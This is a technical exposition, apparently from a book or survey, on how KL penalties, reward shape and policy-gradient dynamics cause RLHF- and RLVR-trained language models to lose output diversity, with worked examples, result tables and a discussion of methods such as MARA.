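### When the reward favours likely text

So far the reward has been separate from the reference model's probabilities. Suppose instead that it contains a term for how likely the reference model finds a response:

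r(y) = q(y) + λ·log π_ref(y)

Here q is quality and λ is the strength of the preference for likely text. Since exp((λ/β)·log π_ref(y)) equals π_ref(y)^(λ/β), the tilted distribution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + λ/β) · exp(q(y)/β)

Wang and colleagues call this the tempered and tilted distribution, because applying a temperature to a distribution raises it to a power. A positive λ sharpens the reference model. If λ = −β, the power is zero and the reference probabilities drop out of the formula.

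A and B have equal quality, and their reference probabilities are in the ratio 5:3. Raising those probabilities to the power of 3 changes the ratio to 125:27, so A's share of the pair rises from 62.5% to 82% although A is no better than before. The ratio now also depends on β. If λ is 0.1, the power is 3 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.01 the power is 11, and A is 276 times as likely as B. Even a weak preference for likely text can therefore nearly eliminate equally good alternatives when the KL penalty is small. Annotators who like familiar wording could introduce such a preference.

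The power in this formula applies to whole responses. Lowering the sampling temperature applies a power to each token separately, which generally gives a different distribution. Suppose a model begins a response with X 60% of the time and with Y 40% of the time. After X there are ten equally likely continuations, and after Y there is only one. Each response that begins with X then has a probability of 6%, and the one that begins with Y has a probability of 40%. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling them raises the probability of Y to 82%. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares and rescales the probabilities of the first token, which raises the probability of X to 69%. The results differ because the first token's probabilities don't reflect how many continuations follow it.

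Raising the temperature is also a poor substitute for raising β when a tuned model's distribution is too narrow. Sampling at temperature 2 halves the effect of the reward, as doubling β would, but it also flattens the reference distribution. In the example, doubling β from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the probability of C from 0.58 to 0.34 and raises that of D, the bad answer, to 0.006. Keeping β at 0.25 and sampling at temperature 2 lowers C only to 0.45 and raises D to 0.013.

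### Is reinforcement learning mostly sharpening?

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning improves reasoning mainly by sharpening, which means concentrating probability on responses that were already likely under the model. If so, the same sharpening that improves reasoning directly reduces variety, and a method that sharpens the model without any task reward should produce similar gains.

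In *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism* (2024), Huang and colleagues used a model's own likelihood as the preference signal for fine-tuning and obtained significant gains. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du sampled approximately from a power of the model's distribution over whole responses, without any training. They used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which builds up a sample through many small random revisions, and the method performed strongly on reasoning tasks.

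Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested the idea by running both kinds of training in the same reinforcement learning framework. One condition rewarded correct mathematical answers. Another rewarded the log-probability of the response under the starting model, with no KL penalty, so the optimum was the single most likely response. They also tried power sampling and beam search, which looks for a highly likely response by extending several candidates in parallel. All three starting models were already instruction-tuned. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt on Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, and on AIME 2024, a harder competition.

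| | Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.3 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| Power sampling, power 1 | 47.7 | 30.5 | 22.4 |
| Power sampling, power 4 | 65.8 | 46.3 | 27.6 |
| Beam search | 69.2 | 44.8 | 30.0 |
| Trained on likelihood, best checkpoint | 63.5 | 40.9 | 35.4 |
| Trained on likelihood, end of training | 19.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| Trained on correctness, end of training | 66.9 | 51.5 | 40.9 |

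On Math-500, sharpening at decoding time accounts for much or all of the gain. On AIME it adds almost nothing, while training on correctness adds 11 points. Training on likelihood helps at first, but accuracy then collapses. Mittal and colleagues attribute the collapse to response length, because every extra token lowers the probability of a response and the most likely responses therefore tend to be very short. The training reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which suggests that the problem was the optimum of that reward rather than a failure of the optimiser. When they fixed the length to remove the advantage of short responses, Qwen2.5-3B finished at 60.0 instead of 19.6.

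The power sampling results are less reliable. A power of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, so its scores should match the starting model's, but they are 7 to 11 points lower. The sampler or its settings evidently reduce accuracy. A power of 4 scores 5 points higher on AIME than a power of 1, so the comparison probably understates how much sharpening can help.

Mild sharpening also did better than the collapse suggests. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B toward its own distribution raised to the power 1.25, with no information about correctness. At the end of training, it solved 35.2% of problems from the AIME 2024 competition and 15.3% from the HMMT 2025 competition. On HMMT, the starting model solved 9.4% and the model trained on correctness solved 16.6%. Sharpening accounts for a good part of the gain on some tests, but not all of it.

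The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts depends more on variety. On Math-500, training Qwen2.5-3B on correctness barely changed this figure, which was 87.5% before training and 87.9% after. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, as the sharpening account predicts. On AIME 2024, the figure for Qwen3-4B rose from 45.6% to 66.7%. Sharpening alone is unlikely to explain that rise, though the starting model might have solved some of those problems given more attempts.

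Sharpening also changes the proportions among correct answers, whereas the optimum for a correctness reward with a KL penalty preserves them. It makes common answers more likely relative to rarer ones, whether or not they are correct.

### Changing β after training

A developer who finds a tuned model too narrow would normally have to train it again with a larger β. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to imitate this by combining the tuned model with its reference. If π*_β is the optimum for β, its log-ratio to the reference equals r/β plus a constant. Multiplying this log-ratio by λ gives λr/β, which is the tilt for a penalty coefficient of β/λ (λ is now a mixing weight, not a preference for likely text). Therefore

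π*_(β/λ)(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π*_β(y)^λ

In logarithms, this is a weighted sum of the two models' log-probabilities. A weight of 0 gives the reference model, and a weight of 1 gives the tuned model. A weight of one half imitates training with twice the β, and weights above 1 imitate training with a smaller β. In the example, combining the reference model with the optimum for β = 1, with a weight of λ = 4, gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.262, 0.157 and 0.581. These are the same as the probabilities at the optimum for β = 0.25.

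For long responses the method is only approximate because it mixes the log-probabilities at each token, for the same reason that token-level temperature differs from raising the whole distribution to a power. It also requires running two models for every token, and it accurately reproduces the effect of another β only if the tuned model is close to its own optimum. In a related method, Wang and colleagues avoid the token-level approximation by drawing n complete responses from one model and choosing among them with weights based on the log-probabilities and rewards that several models assign.

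Unlike a higher temperature, mixing in the reference model restores variety without changing the ratio between equally good answers.

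## Why the optimum can hold only a few answers

Researchers often blame the loss of variety on the direction of the KL divergence. They argue that RLHF must concentrate a model on a few answers because it minimises a reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. *Beyond Mode Collapse* applies this argument to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm common in RLVR that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. It says the reverse KL narrows the range of solutions by reinforcing the first high-reward solution that training finds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also call the reverse KL mode-seeking. They note that RLVR often makes a model better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it in many, and think the field has overlooked other divergences as a remedy.

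When the RLHF objective includes a KL penalty, maximising it means minimising the reverse KL divergence KL(π‖π*), where π is the policy being trained and π* is the optimal policy. But some developers leave the penalty out in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the optimum can still be a single answer, so the reverse KL cannot be the whole explanation for the loss of diversity.

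### When the reverse KL seeks modes

The term "mode-seeking" comes from variational inference, where the approximation is often much simpler than the target. Suppose the target has two equal bell-shaped peaks, at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the approximation must be a single bell curve. One candidate matches the right-hand peak exactly. Another covers both peaks, with the target's overall mean of 0 and standard deviation of 3.16.

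| | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Curve on the right-hand peak | 0.69 | 8.3 |
| Wide curve over both peaks | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Neither curve matches the target, and the two divergences rank the two curves differently. The reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve on one peak, because the wide curve often produces values near 0, where the target has almost no probability. The forward KL is much lower for the wide curve, because the narrow one almost never produces values near −3, where the target has another peak.

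If the approximation can take any shape, minimizing either divergence gives the target itself. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that for this reason the classical intuition is a poor guide to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their 2025 preprint, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, illustrates this by fitting a two-peaked target first with a bell curve and then with a distribution that has a separate probability for each outcome. The second distribution recovers both peaks under either divergence.

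Training with the forward KL can also lose a mode. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that when the data come only from a new task, forward-KL training drives the weight of the old cluster to zero. The old cluster is missing from the data, so the model can cover its target perfectly without it.

### Whether a language model can fit its target

A language model is far more flexible than a bell curve. If a prompt asks for a colour, the network has a separate logit for each colour and can represent any split of probability among them. Representing an arbitrary split among long responses is harder, because the same weights have to work for every prompt and one bad token among several hundred can ruin a proof.

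*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when the network falls short. It considers rewards of 1 for valid answers and 0 for invalid ones, and a family of policies that includes the reference model but not the ideal policy, which would give only valid answers. Let μ and μ′ be the shares of valid answers that two policies π and π′ produce. Then

KL(π‖π*) − KL(π′‖π*) = [KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π′‖π_ref)] − (μ − μ′)/β

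As β falls, the last term grows while the bracket stays the same, so any advantage in validity eventually outweighs a greater distance from the reference. Suppose the best varied policy that the network can represent is 2 nats from the reference and gives valid answers 98% of the time. A narrow policy that gives only one kind of answer is 5 nats away and is valid 99.5% of the time. The narrow policy is closer to π* when 0.015/β exceeds 3, which happens when β is below 0.005. A varied policy that was always valid would be closer to π* than either, but this network cannot represent one.

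The mode-seeking argument can be right about language models if a network has more difficulty producing many different correct answers than producing one, a condition the argument's proponents seldom state. That seems plausible for long chains of reasoning but not for a choice between two words. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes its conclusion as a qualitative prediction. It is qualitative because, as the example above shows, the outcome depends on how much validity the network gains by narrowing its range of answers, and the theory does not give that amount.

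### How the target itself becomes narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues offer a different explanation, which needs no limit on the network. They argue that π* itself often has most of its probability on one kind of answer, so a perfect optimiser with unlimited computation would still produce a narrow model. They call a distribution multimodal if all high-reward answers have high probability. Their argument uses the earlier formula for the ratio of two answers' probabilities at the optimum, now in logarithms:

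log[π*(y_1)/π*(y_2)] = log[π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2)] + (r(y_1) − r(y_2))/β

If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their odds under the optimal policy depend only on the reward gap divided by β. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 gives odds of e^100, or about 2.7 × 10^43 to one. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that annotators prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time, yet the optimal policy would almost never produce the other one.

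The older experiments used much larger coefficients. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues chose for news summaries, a gap of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by only 2.7. But their rewards had a standard deviation of 1, and a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 22,000. So the target can be narrow at these larger coefficients too, if good answers differ noticeably in reward.

Under the same formula for π*, every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but an answer with odds of 10^43 to one against it will in practice never be sampled.

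Raising β spreads the optimum over more answers, but it can also make bad answers more likely. Suppose the reference model is wrong 99% of the time, with a reward of 0, and splits the other 1% equally between answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9. To keep the odds between those two answers within 2:1, β must be at least 0.144, and at that value the optimum still gives wrong answers 11% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues found this trade-off in a simulation with 100 possible tokens. The policy collapsed onto the token with the highest reward at low β, while at high β it covered the good tokens better, though imperfectly, and chose bad ones more often.

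An entropy bonus does not avoid the trade-off. If a developer adds η times the policy's entropy to the penalised objective, the optimum becomes proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η))

Adding the entropy bonus to the KL penalty gives the original optimum at a temperature of (β+η)/β, applied to whole responses. Like any increase in temperature, this makes bad answers more likely as well as neglected good ones. With the entropy bonus alone, the optimum no longer depends on the reference model, but at η = 0.001 a reward gap of 0.1 still makes the higher-reward answer e^100 times as likely as the other.

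### Equal rewards and unequal methods

If two answers have equal rewards, their relative odds are the same in the optimum as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. RLVR usually gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so correct answers keep their relative odds. Suppose the reference model solves a problem with a familiar method 19.8% of the time and an unusual one 0.2% of the time, and is wrong the other 80% of the time. At a small β, the optimum uses the familiar method 99% of the time and the unusual one 1%, and lowering β further doesn't change that ratio.

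GX-Chen and colleagues count this as designed collapse, which fits their definition because one good answer has a low probability. But training has made the unusual method five times as common as before. The imbalance comes entirely from the reference model, and the objective does not correct it. If the reference model had used the two methods equally often, this optimum would too.

Differences in success rate between methods weaken that protection. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 85%. A policy that could exclude its own mistakes would use the two methods in the ratio 90:85. A real model often cannot predict whether an attempt will succeed, and may only be able to change how often it tries each method. The methods then have average rewards of 0.90 and 0.85, even though every correct answer earns the same reward. At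 β = 0.001, the optimum favours the more reliable method by e^50 to one.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a similar result for "strategies", their term for groups of responses that training tends to reinforce or suppress together. If the best strategy's reward exceeds the second-best's by a large enough multiple of β, the optimum places nearly all its probability on the best one. The theorem covers the KL divergence and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that never exceeds log 2, and it assumes that each strategy's reward is fixed. On a set of mathematics problems, the strategies broadly matched solution methods that people would recognise.

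By the log-odds formula, a strategy's reward must exceed the others' by 6.8β for its probability to rise from 10% under the reference model to 99% at the optimum. At β = 0.001, an advantage of 0.7 percentage points in success rate is enough.

### When rewards and reference odds pull in opposite directions

Sometimes a rarer answer has the higher reward. The two terms in the formula then have opposite signs, and exactly one β makes the answers equally likely:

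β = (r(y_2) − r(y_1)) / (log π_ref(y_1) − log π_ref(y_2))

In a simulated example, GX-Chen and colleagues gave two groups of tokens rewards of 0.75 and 1. Their log-probabilities under the reference model were −4.05 and −5.95 respectively, so the lower-reward tokens started out about 6.7 times as likely as the higher-reward ones. The formula gives equal probabilities at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132, and in the simulation the policy did switch from favoring the lower-reward tokens at β = 0.15 to favoring the higher-reward tokens at β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the higher-reward tokens would be about 10^10 times as likely as the lower-reward ones.

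A single β generally can't make more than two answers equally likely. In the four-answer example, A and C become equally likely at β = 0.415, with probability 0.383 each, while B has 0.230. B and C become equally likely at β = 0.72, and no finite β balances A and B, because their rewards are equal. A training run normally uses one β for thousands of prompts, each with its own rewards and reference odds. A value that keeps a good mixture of answers for one prompt will make the output for another almost deterministic.

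### The price of losing answers

The reverse KL also shows how cheaply a policy can abandon most of what the reference model says. Suppose a policy keeps only a set of answers whose total reference probability is m, without changing their proportions. Each surviving answer's probability rises by a factor of 1/m, so the log-ratio is −ln m for every response the policy gives, and the reverse KL is

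KL(π‖π_ref) = −ln m

This is the smallest divergence possible for a policy limited to the same answers, because any change in their proportions would increase it. The table gives the divergence in units of reward.

| Share of the reference kept | Reverse KL (nats) | Cost at β = 0.1 | Cost at β = 0.01 | Cost at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.069 | 0.0069 | 0.0007 |
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 0.0023 |
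| 1/100 | 4.6 | 0.46 | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| 1/22,000 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

At β = 0.01, a policy that drops 99% of the reference distribution incurs a KL penalty of 0.046 units of reward. In RLVR, it would offset this penalty by raising its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. A KL target of 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues used in one experiment, would allow a policy to keep only the share of the reference distribution shown in the last row.

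The penalty for dropping a minority answer is even smaller. If the reference model gives an answer with a small probability p, dropping only that answer produces a KL divergence of −ln(1 − p), which is roughly p nats. For an answer that appears 1% of the time, that is about 0.01 nats, or a penalty of 0.0001 units of reward at β = 0.01.

If all rewards are equal, dropping an answer increases the KL penalty without increasing the reward, so the optimum keeps every answer. But the increase in the penalty is so small that a slight flaw in the reward model, or a slight preference for one style, can outweigh it.

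### Why a forward-KL penalty may not help

Since the forward KL is infinite for a policy that drops an answer entirely, penalising it seems a natural remedy, yet the optimum can still be narrow. The quantity to maximise is now

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π_ref(y)·log(π_ref(y)/π(y))

Only the part β·Σ π_ref(y)·log π(y) of the penalty depends on the policy. At the optimum, a small increase in any answer's probability must have the same effect on the objective, or moving probability between answers would improve it. For each answer, that effect is r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y). Calling the common value Λ and solving for π gives the form that GX-Chen and colleagues derive:

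π_fwd(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is larger than the highest reward, and its exact value is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. For the four answers A to D, the two penalties give these optima:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.05 | 0.00015 | 0.00009 | 0.99976 | below 10^−13 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.030 | 0.920 | 0.0017 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0006 | 0.9984 | 0.00003 |

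The forward KL keeps more of A and B at β = 0.05, but also more of the bad answer D. At β = 0.001, C has almost all the probability. The penalty rises slowly as an answer's probability falls, and becomes infinite only at exactly zero. Each tenfold fall adds 2.3 nats multiplied by that answer's reference probability. The nearly collapsed policy in the last row has a forward KL of 5.1 nats, so its penalty is only 0.005 units of reward.

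A and B have equal rewards, so their probabilities stay in the ratio 5:3 under the forward penalty too. Unlike the reverse penalty, though, the forward penalty can produce an optimum that favours answers the reference model never gives. Suppose a fifth answer has a reference probability of zero and a reward of 2, higher than all the others. The forward KL does not penalise probability placed on this answer, and at β = 0.05 the optimal policy gives it 94% of the time.

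GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, for rewards in general, the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target. The objective averages the penalty over the reference model's samples but the reward over the policy's own. Minimising a true forward KL toward π* would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*. Methods approximate this when they filter a model's answers by reward and then imitate those that pass, and the variety of the result depends on the variety of the answers imitated.

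The preprint concludes that variety depends mainly on β and on the relative sizes of rewards and reference probabilities, rather than on the type of KL. The abstract of the conference version gives more weight to the regulariser, which it says determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. The table better supports the later wording. At β = 0.05, one penalty produces A more than 300 times as often as the other, though the same β need not mean the same strength of penalty for both.

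### Building a wider target

If the target is the problem, a developer can change it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which adjusts the rewards so that all sufficiently good answers become equally likely at the optimum. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the algorithm picks as an anchor, z, the one that the reference model finds most likely. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, and every answer at or above it receives

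r̄(y) = r(z) + β·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Good answers get a larger bonus the rarer they are under the reference model. Multiplying π_ref(y) by exp(r̄(y)/β) cancels π_ref(y) and leaves π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good answer. This is the λ = −β case of the formula for rewards that depend on likelihood, restricted to answers above the threshold.

In the four-answer example with β = 0.25 and τ = 1, the anchor is A. Its reward stays at 1, B's rises to 1.128 and C's falls from 1.5 to 1.301. The optimum then gives A, B and C a probability of 0.333 each and D 0.0006. MARA has removed both the reference model's preference for A over B and C's advantage in quality. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since at τ = 1.5 only C would qualify and the target would be as narrow as before.

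MARA takes little compute because it needs no measure of how different two answers are, but it treats every passing string as a separate answer. An idea that a model can phrase in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one phrasing. MARA also removes the reference model's bias toward fluent text among passing answers, so the reward has to filter out clumsy ones.

To test MARA on open-ended questions, GX-Chen and colleagues used it with a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on a sample of real user conversations. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, which measures each answer's reward against the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. They then sampled ten answers to each question in a separate test set and scored their quality with a different reward model. They measured diversity by the variety of short word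 sequences, the average distance between numerical representations of the answers' meanings, and the number of distinct answers among the ten.

| | Quality | Word sequences | Meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
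| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA with the forward KL did best on quality, diversity of word sequences and number of distinct answers. With the reverse KL, the usual penalty in RLHF, MARA's advantage in distinct answers is about the size of the standard error, 0.23 to 0.25. All four trained models scored below the starting model on diversity of meaning, and MARA with the reverse KL scored lowest. GRPO and RLOO hardly reduced the number of distinct answers, so MARA had little collapse to repair on that measure.

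The molecular experiments gave smaller gains. A language model writes molecules as strings of characters, and the reward combines a molecule's predicted binding to a protein, how drug-like it is, and how feasible it is to make. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm, and allowed each run 10,000 reward calculations. In one of the two tasks, the average number of unique molecules with a reward above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834, and the number above 0.85 rose from 1,614 to 1,796. Broader structural diversity did not clearly improve, and the number of structurally separate groups at the 0.80 threshold fell from 67 to 59.

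Some of the gain also depends on the settings. In the other task, which allowed only one common type of chemical reaction, MARA raised the number of molecules above 0.85 from 1,098 to 1,235. When GX-Chen and colleagues doubled the weight of the reward relative to the original model, plain REINVENT found 1,488 and MARA found 1,404. Runs varied too much for either comparison to be decisive.

### The "1 or 2" task

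MARA's clearest success came on a much simpler problem, which also tests the theory most directly. GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and answer in a fixed format. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Many of the MARA runs ended with a nearly even split. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended with a single answer, across several random seeds and values of β from 0.001 to 0.03.

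Because all valid responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy should have kept the reference model's odds of a valid response ending in 1 rather than 2. Reasoning written before the answer doesn't change this, because the optimum multiplies the probability of every valid response by the same factor, exp(1/β), before normalization.

The results could fit the theory if the reference model almost always gave the same answer. GX-Chen and colleagues report that the base model found 1 likelier than 2, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives the odds. At odds of 99:1, the optimum would have an entropy of 0.06 nats and would look collapsed, though 500 answers should still include about five 2s. At 3:1, the entropy would be 0.56 nats, not far below the 0.69 of a fair coin, and the plain runs would have ended far from their optimum. A few hundred samples from the base model would show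 which ratio is closer.

Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but the others settled on 2, which is less likely under the reference model. Even very lopsided odds could not explain the runs that settled on 2, because when the rewards are equal, the answer that is more likely under the reference model is also more likely at the optimum, for any β.

The penalty did little to prevent this outcome. If 2 made up a quarter of the reference model's valid answers, a policy that gave only 1 would lose 0.29β in the objective, or 0.009 units of reward at β = 0.03. A policy that gave only 2 would lose 1.39β, or 0.04 units. Chance fluctuations during training could overwhelm differences this small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies collapsing onto a few outcomes even when the alternatives earn equal rewards. MARA's success does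 not identify the cause, because its bonuses change both the rewards throughout training and the final target. But the training process must have narrowed the runs that settled on 2, since no target with these rewards favours that answer.

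## Why the trained model can be narrower than the optimum

Training can miss the tilted distribution, as it did in the "1 or 2" runs that settled on 2. It is guaranteed to reach it only if it runs to convergence on exact gradients. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, uses only responses that the model happens to produce, and estimates each gradient from a small sample of them. These limits can make the trained model's outputs less varied than the optimum's.

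### How likely answers pull ahead

Consider a prompt with one-token answers, where answer i has a logit z_i and a probability π_i. The expected reward is Σ π_j·r_j, and its derivative with respect to each logit is

∂/∂z_i Σ π_j·r_j = π_i·(r_i − r̄)

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same expression for a policy-gradient update. The logit of a token changes by its probability times its advantage, which is the amount by which its reward exceeds a baseline.

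Suppose the policy gives two correct answers, F and G, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer, W, with probability 0.1. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and W gets 0, so the average reward is 0.9. The gradients with respect to the logits are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for F, 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for G and 0.1 × (−0.9) = −0.09 for W. F and G have the same reward, but F's logit rises twice as fast because the model produces F twice as often. After one step of size 1, the probabilities of F, G and W are 0.614, 0.298 and 0.088. G loses probability even though it is correct and its logit rose, because F's logit rose more.

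The table shows the effect of following these exact gradients in small steps, without a KL penalty, until W has almost disappeared. It compares each stage with the tilted distribution that has the same accuracy.

| | F | G | W | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Gradient steps, W at 1% | 0.792 | 0.198 | 0.010 | 0.115 |
| Tilted, same accuracy | 0.660 | 0.330 | 0.010 | 0.072 |
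| Gradient steps, W at 0.1% | 0.908 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0.263 |
| Tilted, same accuracy | 0.666 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.099 |

The odds of F against G grow from 2:1 to 4:1 and then 10:1, while the tilted distribution keeps them at 2:1. The trained policy also ends up further from the reference than its accuracy requires. Neither sampling error nor a faulty reward causes this. If each logit changed by r_i − r̄, without the factor π_i, F and G would rise together and their odds would stay at 2:1. The natural policy gradient, a variant of the method, updates the logits this way for a simple softmax policy. In a real network, the same weights produce the probabilities for many prompts, so the three-answer calculation is only a guide.

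d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe this process as a feedback loop. A solution with a small early lead appears more often in the samples, receives more reinforcement and becomes more likely still. As a solution becomes rare, both its chance of being sampled and its expected gradient approach zero, which makes the loss hard to reverse. They tested the idea on problems with many correct solutions, such as graph colouring, where a program checks each answer and also identifies which solution it is. For Qwen2.5-3B, they measured the chance that two correct responses give different solutions, under three training objectives in five kinds of task. It fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On Python problems, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way, and after one form of training it did so for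 as few as 22.

### Drift when every answer is correct

Once W is gone, every remaining answer has the average reward, so the exact gradient is zero, but a gradient estimated from samples may not be. If the algorithm uses the raw reward of 1 and a step size η, sampling an answer k raises its logit by η·(1 − π_k) and lowers the logit of every other answer j by η·π_j. These changes average to zero over many samples, but each one moves the policy. If two correct answers have probability 0.5 each and η is 1, sampling one of them once raises its probability to 0.73, which makes the next sample more likely to be the same answer.

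*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this drift reduces variety on average. Let U be the uniform distribution over the correct choices. Once the policy π has eliminated the wrong choices, the expected value of KL(U‖π) never falls from one step to the next, because KL(U‖π) is convex in the logits and random changes with a mean of zero cannot lower the average of a convex function.

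In one experiment, a small one-layer transformer learned to find paths between pairs of nodes in a graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling. Eventually the model produced only one path for each pair, and further training lowered its accuracy on new pairs.

The theorem assumes raw rewards of 0 and 1 with no baseline. GRPO and many of its relatives subtract the average reward of the responses to the same prompt, so a group of all-correct responses causes no update. D'Aliberti and colleagues note that two of the methods they used learn only from groups with both correct and incorrect responses. For such methods, the drift on a prompt pauses once every sampled answer is correct. Before that point, chance still determines which correct answers appear in the mixed groups. For example,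 an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16.

A KL term counteracts the drift by effectively replacing the reward r_i with r_i − β·log(π_i/π_ref,i), which raises the reward for answers that have become rarer than they were in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers equal probability. If one has fallen to 10%, the KL term's gradient on its logit is 0.198β. At 1% the gradient is 0.045β, and at 0.1% it is 0.007β. This correction weakens as the answer gets rarer because the factor π_i multiplies the penalty as well as the reward. At β = 0.001, even the largest of these gradients is 0.0002, compared with 0.06 for F in the earlier example. If every sampled response is the same answer, an algorithm that puts the penalty in the reward and subtracts the group average makes no correction.

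Wang and colleagues also describe where training with a KL term can settle. At these points, each next step in the path has a probability that is either zero or proportional to its original probability times exp(p/λ), where p is the chance that the step leads to a valid path and λ is the penalty coefficient. The nonzero probabilities again follow the tilted distribution, but a step whose probability has fallen to zero can stay there even though the optimum would include it. In their experiments, a larger coefficient left more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy. They expect the penalty to help when the original model is already capable and to hinder learning when that model is weak.

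### Estimating the penalty

A program cannot sum over every possible response, so it estimates the reverse KL from samples. The three usual estimators, which John Schulman popularised in an online note, are

k1 = log(π/π_ref)

k2 = ½·[log(π/π_ref)]²

k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

The table applies them to the earlier colour example, in which the reference probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| | Policy's probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
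|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| Blue | 0.29 | −0.034 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Green | 0.01 | −2.996 | 4.487 | 16.004 |
| Average over the policy | | 0.196 | 0.085 | 0.196 |

The true reverse KL is 0.196 nats, so k1 and k3 are unbiased and k2 is not. Developers often prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples when the policy is close to the reference. Here the policy has nearly stopped producing green, and k3 varies far more than k1 because one sample in a hundred has a k3 value of 16.

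An accurate estimate of the divergence does not guarantee an accurate gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out. Changing the policy changes both the value of the estimate for each response and how often the model produces that response. The gradient of the average of an estimator k therefore has two parts:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k·∇log π]

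A program that puts k in the reward treats it as a fixed number and computes only the second part of the gradient, while one that puts k in the loss differentiates it directly and computes only the first part.

This omission is harmless for k1 in the reward, because the missing part is the average of ∇log π, which is always zero since probabilities sum to one. For the same reason, k1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise to training but no penalty. Although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, putting it in the loss gives the correct gradient, because differentiating half the square of the log-ratio gives log(π/π_ref)·∇log π.

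When k3 is used in the loss, its π_ref/π term contributes −(π_ref/π)·∇log π to the gradient. Averaged over the policy's samples, this equals −Σ π_ref·∇log π, the gradient of the forward KL. A developer who intends to penalise the reverse KL therefore penalises the forward KL, which leads to a different optimum. In small simulations, Tang and Munos found that runs with k3 in the loss approached the forward-KL optimum rather than the tilted distribution. When they used the correct gradient, the policy came closer to the tilted distribution as the number of samples per step grew.

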